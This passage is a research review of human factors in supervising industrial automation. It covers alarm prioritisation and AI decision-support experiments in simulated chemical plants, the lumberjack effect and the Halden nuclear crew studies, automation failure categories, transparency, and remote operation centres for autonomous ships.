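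Fewer alarms didn't reduce flaring, perhaps because the display showed the faulty valve as closed. Removing some 245 other alarms didn't help the operator find it. The operator had to notice an inconsistency, such as gas flowing where there should have been none. Safe park made more than 100 moves for the operator, which left time to look for such signs.

However, flaring is an imperfect measure of how fast operators found the valve, because safe park may have reduced flaring directly by closing other valves sooner. The operators also knew safe park well, because their site had introduced it about 20 years earlier, whereas the five-alarm design was new to them. With eleven people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the alarms.

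### The formaldehyde plant: adding one tool at a time

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, report an experiment with 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups of 23:

- The baseline group had unranked alarms and procedures on paper.
- The ranked-alarm group had the same paper procedures, but its alarms had priorities.
- The on-screen group had ranked alarms and procedures on a screen.
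- The AI group had all of this plus a box with suggestions from an AI program.

The plant had 80 alarms. Ranked alarms appeared in red, orange or yellow, and unranked ones in white (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). The 2025 paper calls the ranking "alarm rationalization", but the baseline and ranked-alarm groups received about the same number of alarms in the alarm flood, so the experiment mainly tested colour-coded priority.

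Each participant faced three scenarios. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply itself failed. The participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and meanwhile turn down a pump to keep the tank's pressure from falling too fast.

In the hardest scenario, an alarm flood accompanied a cooling fault that nobody could fix from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator dealt with the fault.

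The researchers analysed data from 87 people. Ranking the alarms made little difference in the two easier scenarios, but in the alarm flood significantly fewer people in the ranked-alarm group failed (p = 0.034), and the group kept the reactor under control for longer. The baseline group scored higher on accuracy in the flood, but the paper defines accuracy as a squared error, so it is unclear whether a higher score is better.

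Moving the procedures from paper to screen sped up the response in the easiest scenario but made no significant difference to the number of failures in any scenario.

### How the AI program reached its advice

The core of the program described in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) is an influence diagram, not a language model. The diagram is a network of probabilities that links readings, faults, possible actions and their consequences. The researchers built it largely from the physical equations of the process.

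The program detects a fault by checking whether readings fit together. For two readings, A and B, the measure of conflict is

conf = log [P(A) × P(B) / P(A and B)]

As a made-up example, suppose automatic mode is on 90 per cent of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10 per cent of the time, but both happen together only 1 per cent of the time. If they were unrelated, they would coincide 9 per cent of the time. The conflict is log(0.09/0.01) = log 9, and a value above zero indicates that something is wrong. The program then recalculates the conflict assuming a particular fault, such as a failed control valve, and reports that fault if the conflict disappears.

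It next compares possible actions by their expected utility:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of [value of outcome × probability of outcome]

Accidents have large negative values; a tank explosion, for instance, costs about a million dollars. The program projects the plant ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and recommends the actions with the highest expected utility. In the easiest scenario, it recommends switching to manual control and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.

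A range is hard to act on, so a second component picks an exact figure, here 5.6. This component learned by trial and error to keep the process steady. The program uses the figure only if it falls within the recommended range, which is a sensible precaution because the learned component is much harder to check than the diagram.

The method is hard to scale up. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that modelling the whole process for the alarm-flood scenario was infeasible, so they built a smaller model for that fault.

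### Faster reactions, but no clear fall in failures

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 21 people who had the AI program with 21 who did not. Both groups worked with ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. Reaction time was how long people took to switch the affected control to or from automatic. In the first two scenarios, response time was how long they took to make the main correction.

| Scenario | Reaction, without AI | Reaction, with AI | Response, without AI | Response, with AI |
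|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
| Cooling fault with alarm flood | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

The differences in reaction time in the first two scenarios are very large, at about 1.7 and 2.5 standard deviations. The difference in response time when the nitrogen supply failed is about 1.5 standard deviations. Only these three differences are statistically significant.

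Part of the gain probably comes from earlier warning. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the panel showed the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, while people without the program had to wait for the alarm or notice the change themselves.

In the 2025 paper, response time in the flood scenario means how long a participant kept the reactor under control before its temperature shot up, so a longer time is better. If the table uses the same definition, the AI group's 680 seconds is worse than 788, although the difference could be due to chance.

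The AI program also made the consequences less severe when the nitrogen supply failed (p = 0.004), but it didn't significantly change the number of failures in any scenario. Almost everyone succeeded in the easiest scenario, which left little room for improvement, but there was plenty of room in the flood scenario.

Amazu and colleagues used two statistical models to estimate the chance of success in the flood, and which group did best depends on the model.

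| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 31% | 45% |

The paper's conclusion is based on the Bayesian network and suggests that paper procedures with ranked alarms may work best in very complex situations. The network is probably closer to the actual results, because the logistic regression treats the groups as points on a scale from one to four, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall. Even so, the gap between 52 and 31 per cent amounts to four or five people in a group of about 21, and the researchers compared only neighbouring groups. The data are public (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and Abbas, 2024), so anyone could count the successes and run the missing comparison. For now, the benefit of ranking alarms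 is the only reasonably secure finding about failures.

### Workload and situation awareness with AI advice

The measurements by Mietkiewicz and colleagues give little support to their abstract's claim that the program can reduce cognitive workload. Overall NASA-TLX scores and ratings of mental demand and effort did not differ significantly between the groups. Only frustration was rated lower with the program. Heart rate was also slightly lower, but this result was borderline, came from only 31 people and was not adjusted for differences in their normal heart rates.

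They also report worse situation awareness with AI support. The AI group scored lower on SPAM, which asks questions during the task, while self-ratings on SART showed no difference. Over-reliance on the program could explain the lower score, but so could the questions. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* that the AI group got different questions, some of them about the suggestion instead of the alarm. The AI group also got its first question as early as the second minute, when it had had less time to learn about the fault than the many others who got theirs around the sixth.

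The observers' notes also suggest why the AI helped so little in the flood. Many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when short of time. Several didn't notice its suggestions at first. Those who followed both sometimes thought the two conflicted and gave up on the AI. The experiment therefore measured the effect of offering advice, which may be smaller than the effect of following it.

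Participants found the alarm flood hard to ignore. The supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them did so exclusively. Separately, one participant accidentally pressed the emergency shutdown button when trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

Amazu and colleagues recommend showing suggestions only when operators ask for them, so that operators use their own judgement first. They did not test this approach. It might protect operators' understanding of the plant, but it would also reduce the gain in speed, which was the program's clearest benefit.

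### Predicting failure from control system logs

Control systems record which alarms operators acknowledge and which screens they open. Amazu and colleagues used such records from all four groups to predict who would fail. This method needs no headset or eye tracker, so a plant could in principle use it every day.

The Bayesian network was right 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for guessing that everyone succeeds. It caught about 18 of the 23 failures and raised three or four false alarms among the 59 successes. The logistic regression was slightly less accurate, at 86 per cent.

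In both models, the number of alarms and the scenario were the strongest predictors of failure. In the logistic regression, people who had more alarms failed more often, while those who opened more of the detailed plant displays failed less often. Reaction time, which the AI program improved most, did not help to predict failure in either model.

These accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method would work in a real control room. The models were given the scenario as an input, which nobody at a plant would be able to supply. They also used totals for the whole scenario. In the flood, a participant failed if the reactor set off its very high temperature alarm, and the alarm count includes that alarm. To some extent, the models were therefore detecting failures that had already happened. A fairer test would check whether they could still identify the people who needed help from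 only the first few minutes of each log.

When the researchers added questionnaire answers to the analysis, self-rated situation awareness became the strongest predictor and the number of alarms was no longer a predictor. But participants rated their awareness after each scenario, when they could already have known that the reactor had overheated.

### Earlier warnings and the right diagnosis

Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, tested a simpler aid, a display called Early Warning. It showed which alarms were about to sound, on average 28 seconds ahead, but did not suggest a cause.

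Sixty-one chemical engineering students watched a simulated distillation column. When a fault occurred, such as a failing pump or a loss of hot oil, they chose the cause from a list. Each student did two scored tasks with Early Warning and two without, in random order.

With Early Warning, participants gave their diagnosis after 124 seconds on average, compared with 144 without it (p = 0.033). Accuracy did not improve, at 0.65 out of 1 with the warnings and 0.70 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174).

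The students evidently used the extra time. In one scenario, 17 of the 31 with Early Warning opened the graph for a rising temperature, and eight of them did so before its alarm sounded. They saw the same information as everyone else, only sooner. In Endsley's terms, the warnings helped with perception, but the students still had to work out themselves what the readings meant.

The warnings may have harmed the weakest students. With Early Warning, the lowest-scoring third clicked less and a larger share of their clicks were on relevant readings, but their accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The highest-scoring third had an accuracy of 0.94 with or without the warnings. The paper reports no significance test for the drop, and the researchers formed the groups after seeing the scores, so the result is tentative and needs to be tested in another experiment.

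Speed and accuracy need to be distinguished because operators act on their diagnosis. Saving twenty seconds can help an operator who has found the right valve, but one who has the wrong cause in mind will start the wrong remedy sooner and may then take longer to reconsider. At Toledo, people began draining the drum before anyone had worked out what was filling it. The students in the experiment couldn't act on their answers, so it doesn't show whether Early Warning would have brought the column back to normal faster. Adhitya and colleagues suggest measuring this recovery time, which depends on both the speed and the accuracy of the diagnosis.

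### Students, short sessions and expected faults

Participants in the simulated formaldehyde plant had one hour of training before an hour of tests. Someone with so little experience can't tell which of 80 alarms matters, so colour-coding probably helps them more than it would help an operator with years of experience at the plant. Their inexperience could bias the results on AI advice in either direction, because an experienced operator may need the advice less but would also have months to learn when to rely on it.

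Professionals are harder to test, but Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a study in which 45 working console operators from four Sasol plants each handled six simulated alarm floods. The study had four times as many operators as the ethylene experiment.

Short sessions leave out problems that develop slowly. None of these scenarios lasted more than 45 minutes, and something went wrong in the simulated plant in every one. Participants did not have time to get bored, lose manual skill or come to trust a program because it had been right for a year. The trouble at Toledo, by contrast, built up over most of a day and across several shifts.

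The researchers also told the ethylene operators in advance to expect a compressor trip and a faulty valve, though not which valve. Operators who know that a valve has failed will search for it even through 250 alarms, but without that warning they may need fewer alarms to notice that anything is wrong. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much fewer alarms would reduce flaring in a real upset.

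The AI program had a similar advantage, because its designers knew which faults the test would contain. Its first suggestion did not always work, but it was built to move on to the right one within the same scenario. To test whether operators over-trust such a program, researchers would have to include a fault that it misdiagnoses and count how many operators follow the wrong advice.

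## Experiments on whether more automation makes takeover worse

Bainbridge argued that people who only watch a machine will struggle when they have to take over from it. Researchers test this argument by varying the degree of automation. They predict that more automation will improve routine performance and reduce workload, but that operators will have less situation awareness and do worse when the automation fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall.

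"Falling harder" can mean either a larger drop in performance when automation fails or worse performance after the failure. Suppose operators score 80 with a little automation and 95 with a lot, and both groups score 60 when it fails. The highly automated group drops further, by 35 points instead of 20, but it takes over just as well. Someone deciding whether operators can rescue a plant needs to know the score after the failure, not the size of the drop.

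If the highly automated group scores only 50 after a failure, the extra automation gains 15 points in normal running and loses 10 in a failure. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the automation fails (p) and how much worse it is to lose a point during a failure (c). The two sides balance when

(1 − p) × 15 = p × 10 × c

If all points count equally, the automation is worth having unless it fails more than 60 per cent of the time. If a point lost in a failure counts 10,000 times as much, the automation is worth having only if it fails less often than about once in 6,700 times. A small effect on takeover could therefore matter a great deal in a nuclear plant and hardly at all in a warehouse.

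### Missing the failures of reliable automation

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation dealt with faults on the engine gauges. They had to step in when it missed one. The automation caught a constant share of the faults for some volunteers and alternated between catching many and few for others.

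After about 20 minutes, people using automation of constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. They caught about a third of the failures on average, compared with about four fifths in the other group. But when people only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

People with several tasks seem to have stopped checking the one that the automation appeared to be handling. That is a sensible way to divide attention until the automation fails, and a controller who has to supervise 25 trucks and answer the telephone has the same incentive to do it. A vigilance decrement alone would not explain the result, since the people who only monitored had the duller job.

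The experiment supports the idea that over-trust is one reason people take over late, but it did not vary how much of the task the automation did. The automation also failed many times in each session. People tend to miss the first failure more often than later ones, so an experiment with frequent failures may make operators look more alert than they would be after a year without any.

### Taking over from an expert system

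In 1995, Endsley and Kiris came closer to testing the effect of the degree of automation. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists. They had different levels of control over its decisions until it failed and they had to decide by themselves.

People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people process information less actively when they are only following someone else's decisions. This would explain why an operator can have all the right readings on screen and still not know what they mean.

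Their task was simple enough to learn in one session, and each person worked alone. The failure was easy to recognise because the expert system stopped helping. When a system instead keeps giving wrong advice, the operator first has to notice the need to take over.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber separated the parts of a task that could be automated. Automating physical or routine actions helped most in normal conditions, but people recovered less well when the automation failed. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and raised situation awareness. More automation therefore doesn't always reduce awareness, perhaps because people relieved of one demanding job have more time to observe the rest of the situation.

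### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment varied the degree of automation and measured performance while the automation worked. Each also measured performance after an unexpected failure, situation awareness before the failure, or both.

All four predictions held overall. Higher degrees of automation were associated with better routine performance, lower workload, less situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. The benefit was weaker for workload than for routine performance.

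The researchers used Kendall's tau, which measures whether two rankings agree. In its simplest form,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs of conditions to compare. If awareness falls with each increase in automation, all three pairs are in the opposite order on the two measures and tau is −1; if it rises each time, tau is 1. Tau ignores the size of the differences, so a small fall at every step counts as much as a large one.

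It also gives two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them is statistically significant. A tau of zero can therefore mean either that automation had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect an effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In those four, which used experienced people, tau for routine performance was 1 in one experiment, 0 in two and −0.82 in the other. The negative value means that performance got worse with more automation. Every value they list for situation awareness in these experiments is zero.

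Jamieson and Skraaning take this as a sign that the lumberjack effect does not extend to complex work. But the experiment with the −0.82 had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment had three at each level of automation. Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 air traffic controllers with a program that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the program was unreliable, the controllers tended to do worse with it than by hand, although the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.14). These experiments are weak evidence about professionals either way. The meta-analysis does establish that the effect is common among students working alone on tasks they have just learned.

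### Nuclear crews at Halden

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology tested the predictions on licensed nuclear operators, using 2002 data from the Halden Reactor Project's full-scope simulator, which models an entire plant and its control room. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. They did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

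Eight crews of three followed operating procedures in four conditions. In one they did everything by hand, and in the other three a computerised procedure system did progressively more of the work.

Each crew first spent about half an hour testing the reactor's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves, small valves that operate the larger relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step had not been met. The crew was supposed to close a block valve, which shuts off the same line.

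A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then reopened the relief system, and an automatic reactor shutdown opened it once more. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to stop the reactor from losing coolant and cooling too fast. The crews went through four variants of this scenario, each with a different relief valve stuck.

The operators' opinions were much less favourable to automation than their performance was. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports that operators felt they cooperated less well with the more automated versions and had more out-of-the-loop difficulties. Both effects were clearly significant.

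The effect on situation awareness was less clear. An overall comparison of the four conditions was borderline (p = 0.05), and calculating from its figures gives an effect of about 11 per cent of the relevant variation. The 30 per cent that Jamieson and Skraaning give comes from a test for a steady rise across the four conditions. The overall test also appears to use ratings from 22 individuals. Crew members went through the same events together, so their ratings are less informative than ratings from 22 separate people would be.

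### Whether this was a proper test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, criticised the experiment on five grounds. The most convincing is how it measured situation awareness. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important certain readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings also came after the crew had time to work out what was wrong, so they may not show what anyone understood when the valve stuck.

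Jamieson and Skraaning had reasonable grounds for not using the usual method, which is to freeze the simulation and ask questions. Freezing it would have interrupted the crews, and no measure of situation awareness is well validated for process control. But the measure they used is still inadequate, so the experiment provides little evidence that awareness rose or fell.

The study's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect that exists, is more open to question because it had only eight crews. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios. They estimated that this larger analysis had 94 per cent power, and it still showed no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They had also found expected effects in other Halden experiments with similar methods, so the set-up can detect at least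 some effects.

The larger analysis makes a big effect on takeover unlikely, at least in this task. It had less statistical power to detect smaller effects, so it could have missed one. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that any effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. But even a small effect might matter in a nuclear plant, where one bad takeover can have very serious consequences.

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance. Without that measure, it is impossible to tell whether the more automated crews' performance fell further when the valve stuck. This objection matters less for design, because the experiment could still compare how well crews did after the valve stuck. Jamieson and Skraaning had caused some confusion by listing a result for routine performance in their 2018 summary, although they say in their 2020 paper that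 they did not measure it.

The operators' complaints deserve some weight, as Wickens and colleagues argue. The crews may have kept up their performance only by working around the automation, which might not be possible under worse conditions, or they may have disliked an unfamiliar system. Neither explanation shows that the crews took over badly.

The crews had two possible advantages over laboratory participants. Three people can divide the work, so one can watch the plant while another follows the procedure. Licensed operators also practise taking over in simulators, as Bainbridge recommended. The Halden results may therefore show that teamwork and practice compensate for automation, not that automation has no effect. If so, they would apply poorly to one person running three loaders from a control room.

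All four variants also involved a stuck relief valve, so crews had reason to expect one after the first. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions, which keeps this expectation from systematically favouring one degree of automation but doesn't make the later failures surprising. Even so, while some crews discovered the block valve solution, others used it late or never solved the problem.

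### Other evidence from nuclear control rooms

Qing compared paper procedures, electronic procedures and more automated computer-based procedures for nuclear emergencies. With more automation, operators performed better and had a lower mental workload but also lower situation awareness. This agrees with three of the four predictions and contradicts the Halden result on awareness. The difference could come from the measure, the operators or the design of the procedures, so it would be unwise to ignore either result.

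Jamieson and Skraaning also describe an earlier experiment on procedures, run in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. Automation made routine work more efficient, as predicted, but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. The reported statistics fit a sample of only six people. Most were engineers without an operating licence, although a table in the same presentation calls them licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The experiment therefore adds almost nothing to the case against the lumberjack effect.

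In a Halden study from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and called on operators when something failed. The researchers searched performance data for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and had experts examine 17 probable cases. They concluded that performance had not declined as expected. The study was exploratory, though, and even if operators did stay in the loop for a few hours, that would not show what happens after months of monitoring.

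### Whether degrees of automation can be ranked

Comparing degrees of automation requires some way to rank them. In a study using six Halden scenarios from 1998, experts classified each scenario as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of the automatic devices' activity. They counted actions, added up how long devices were active, and subtracted the work that operators had taken over. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the calculation they used.

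The degree of automation may be too vague an idea to describe a whole plant, even if it is clear in an experiment. This is a more basic difficulty than the number of crews. In the laboratory, an experimenter can change one function and leave the rest alone, but a plant has interlocks, controllers and automatic sequences that come into play at different times, often because of what an operator has just done.

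People who work with automation have run into the same problem. A US Federal Aviation Administration working group found that several airlines had written policies based on a strict hierarchy of automation levels. The airlines gave up the hierarchy because pilots turn on functions such as the autopilot and automatic throttle separately and in different combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

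Designers still have to decide which functions to automate. It is easier to test a specific choice, such as whether the procedure system should close a valve itself or wait for the operator's approval, than to predict its effects from the plant's overall degree of automation.

### What counts as an automation failure

Wickens and colleagues' remaining objection, which started a wider argument, was that the Halden experiment had tested the failure of a valve rather than of the automation. They said that in a proper test, the procedure system itself would have disappeared or recommended a wrong step. They thought it plausible that a working procedure system would help a crew deal with a broken valve, and that more automation would then help more.

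The distinction is sound, but the Halden procedure system also became unable to do its job. It hardly mattered to the crew whether the cause was in the software or a valve. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them and regard any loss of that support as a failure. Some defenders of the lumberjack effect also accept that the stuck valve was a relevant test.

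Skraaning and Jamieson developed their position in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that researchers have defined failure either so narrowly that it leaves out real accidents or so broadly that it explains little. They propose three categories:

- An elementary failure is a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
- A systemic failure arises from the way the automation is connected to other things. A faulty sensor, for instance, can make working software act on false information.
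- A breakdown in human-automation interaction happens when the design does not suit the people using it, for example because it hides the current mode.

Real accidents don't always fit one category. The December 2019 near miss with driverless trucks involved both a failed communications trailer and confusion about the trucks' mode. The list is still useful to experimenters because operators have to respond differently to each kind of failure. The operator knows at once when a power loss has stopped the automation, but after a sensor fault the automation may keep running smoothly towards the wrong result.

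Few experiments test systemic failures. When Kanaan and Donmez applied the failure categories to research on automated driving, they found only two studies that included one. Results from sudden handovers may therefore be a poor guide to cases in which the operator has to discover that the automation is wrong.

In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wants researchers to go further and study how a whole system of people and machines responds. That would suit accidents like the one at Toledo, where people in different places had different pieces of the information. It would also make experiments harder to interpret, because more things would vary at once. A reasonable next step would be to test the same crews, using the same procedures, with a visible stop, a false sensor reading and a wrong recommendation, and compare how long they take to notice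 each.

### Showing what the automation is doing

Automation transparency means showing operators what the automation is doing and why, and often what it predicts will happen next. For example, the Halden procedure system could display that it is waiting at a step, that the reason is a relief valve that still reads open, and that the reactor will keep losing coolant until someone closes the line. These messages would help with perception, comprehension and projection, respectively.

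Some critics think the Halden crews may have taken over equally well in every condition because the system was transparent. If a procedure system stops at the step it cannot complete, it points the crew towards the fault. The experiment did not test this explanation, because it did not compare more and less transparent versions of the system.

Research reviews have found that transparency can improve situation awareness and help people recover from automation failures. Skraaning and Jamieson also reported benefits in 2021 from experiments with professional operators at Halden, but they have warned against too much enthusiasm, partly because people use "transparency" loosely for very different designs. An indicator that a pump is under automatic control and a page explaining a computer's reasoning are both called "transparent", but the page takes much longer to read.

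The permission lines of driverless trucks are also a form of transparency, but they only help a driver who looks at the right moment. Transparency can't reveal a fault that the automation has not detected. If a sensor wrongly shows that a valve is shut, a procedure system may display a clear explanation for going ahead. Operators need a way to check that explanation against an independent reading.

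### Estimating situation awareness from body signals

An automated system could show more information, hand back a task or call for help if it detected that its operator was losing track of the situation. Researchers are trying to estimate situation awareness without interrupting operators' work to ask them questions.

In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark (2025) tested this on 31 people. Participants monitored instruments, handled radio calls, managed fuel and took over steering when the autopilot failed. Sensors recorded their brain activity, blood flow in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating.

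The simulation froze 12 times in 24 minutes, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six on each level of situation awareness. For example, one projection question was whether a fuel tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds. The researchers then looked for combinations of body signals that predicted the scores.

They report accuracy as Q², which compares the model's errors on data it has not seen with the errors from always guessing the average:

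Q² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that is no better than guessing the average scores 0.

| What the model predicted | Q² |
|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 |
| Projection | 0.26 |
| Total score | 0.36 |

Models trained on shuffled scores did worse, so the signals contain some information. But a Q² of 0.36 means the typical error is only about 20 per cent smaller than it would be from always guessing the average score. The score of zero for comprehension is a serious weakness, because operators who have all the readings but misunderstand them are the ones who need help.

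Six yes-or-no questions give a coarse score that depends partly on lucky guesses, which limits how well any model could predict it. The experimenters also varied the participants' workload to produce a range of scores. The sensors may therefore have measured workload as well as awareness, since both the heart and the brain respond to effort. A stronger test would keep workload constant and check whether the model could still identify the participants who understood the situation.

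These results are far too weak to justify letting a machine decide when to pass control to a person. A wrong estimate could cause an unnecessary handover and leave the operator unsure who was in control. Using the estimates to show an occasional extra reminder would be safer.

### Estimating situation awareness from plant and crew data

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework*, used 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2007 and 2021 to identify 11 factors that affect situation awareness in control rooms, including training, teamwork, stress and display design. They also collected data from simulator trials.

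Their model is a dynamic Bayesian network, a network of probabilities that it updates at each step in time. Its basic assumption is that the next state depends only on the present one:

P(all states) = P(first state) × P(second state, given the first) × P(third state, given the second) × …

If stress rises at one step, for example, the model lowers the probability that the operator is fully aware at the next. Assuming that each step depends only on the one before keeps the calculation manageable, but the present state then has to include everything relevant from the past. Unless the model has a factor for recent practice, it may not distinguish an operator who has not run the plant manually for a year from a well-practised colleague.

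A separate neural network uses the factors to predict how operators rate their own awareness on SART. Its predictions were off by 13.8 per cent on average. Chen and colleagues checked the framework in simulated steam generator tube ruptures, in which water from the reactor leaks into the steam system. The predicted and measured scores followed similar trends and did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

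An error of 13.8 per cent is best compared with the error from a simple guess, because ratings often cluster. If everyone rated themselves between 18 and 24, always predicting 21 would never be off by more than 17 per cent and would usually be off by much less. A non-significant difference doesn't prove agreement either, for the same reason that a study of eight crews at Halden could not prove that automation had no effect.

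The model also learned to predict SART scores, which mainly reflect how confident operators are. If an operator confidently misread a leak, a model that accurately predicted that confidence would make the situation look safer than it was. Event reports are also biased because they describe occasions when something went wrong and omit shifts in which equally stressed crews coped well.

Chen and colleagues found that training quality and changes in stress influenced the estimates most. This finding could help a plant decide where to look for problems before an accident. Before using the model as a live warning system, the plant would need to show that the model can identify operators who are wrong about the reactor's state, including those who feel sure they are right.

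## Supervising ships from shore

A ship can take minutes to turn or stop, so an operator ashore has to take over from its automation long before the danger is close. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for shipping, says in *New international framework will regulate ships* that crewless and remotely operated ships are still few, although successful trials are becoming more common.

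### What a remote operations centre does

A remote operations centre is a place ashore from which people can operate some or all of a ship's functions. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) divides the work into monitoring and three kinds of control. Under strategic control, the operator gives instructions to a whole fleet. Under tactical control, the operator influences the decisions of one ship's automation, for example by telling it to pass a fishing boat on the other side. Under direct control, the operator steers the ship by teleoperation.

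In an emergency exercise with a passenger ferry in Stockholm, one operator ashore acted as the ferry's master, the person in command, responsible for navigation, machinery and safety. The operator had video from the ferry, a marine chart overlaid with laser-scanner data, and a panel for the thrusters. Three researchers played passengers, three firefighters took part as rescuers, and a dummy stood in for a person overboard. An operator ashore can bring a ferry alongside someone in the water but cannot lift them out, so a ferry without crew depends on its passengers or on rescuers to do that.

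Erik Veitch's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), presents the Shore Control Lab, a full-scale prototype of such a centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a newer design for the lab that gives the camera picture the most prominent place and explicitly shows the ship's mode and who has authority over it. The people who boarded the stopped haul trucks in December 2019 lacked that information about the trucks. Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design* describes a project to turn experimental set-ups like the lab into working centres for different types of vessel.

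Shore centres seem to be starting with few ships. In Stockholm one operator supervised one ferry, and trials in Japan's MEGURI 2040 project use four ships and two centres, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). A mine controller, by contrast, may run 25 trucks. This may be partly because a truck can wait on the road until the controller has time for it, while a ship without propulsion drifts.

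### When the link or the operator fails

Stopping the engine is a poor response to a lost connection. A ship needs a fallback state, chosen in advance, that it enters when it can no longer operate within its set limits. It might anchor, hold its position or proceed slowly to a waiting area. Anchoring works only in fairly shallow water, and holding position takes power and working thrusters, so the right fallback may change several times during a voyage.

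The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, covers these failures. Under the code, the connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and the most important data should get through first when capacity drops. If the link becomes too poor, the ship should enter a fallback state where necessary and notify its operators. If the centre fails, it should still be possible to transfer control safely. After a security breach, for example, another control location, which may be on the ship, can take over.

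A failure of the operator is harder to detect, because the link still works and nothing on the ship indicates a problem. Chirgwin saw mine controllers fall asleep at their desks, and a person watching a ship cross open water has even less to do. For fires, the code requires a second alarm to sound at the control stations and throughout the ship if nobody acknowledges the first. The same approach would suit collision alerts, with the ship entering its fallback state as the last step if nobody responds.

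### The NTNU experiment

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people on a simulator. They varied five things, each with two settings:

- the participant was a navigator or a video game player
- passive monitoring lasted 5 or 30 minutes
- the participant supervised one vessel or three
- the time available to deal with the problem was 20 or 60 seconds
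- a decision support system was available or not.

According to Veitch's dataset, the vessels in the experiment were autonomous ferries. Each participant dealt with two problems. In one, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. In the other, the participant had to detect the event and take over without being asked.

People performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Gamers and navigators both had useful skills, and neither group did better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

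Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, so there was probably one person for each. That is enough to compare the 16 people who supervised three vessels with the 16 who supervised one, but it gives only weak evidence on whether decision support matters more with three vessels than with one, which a company planning a centre would want to know.

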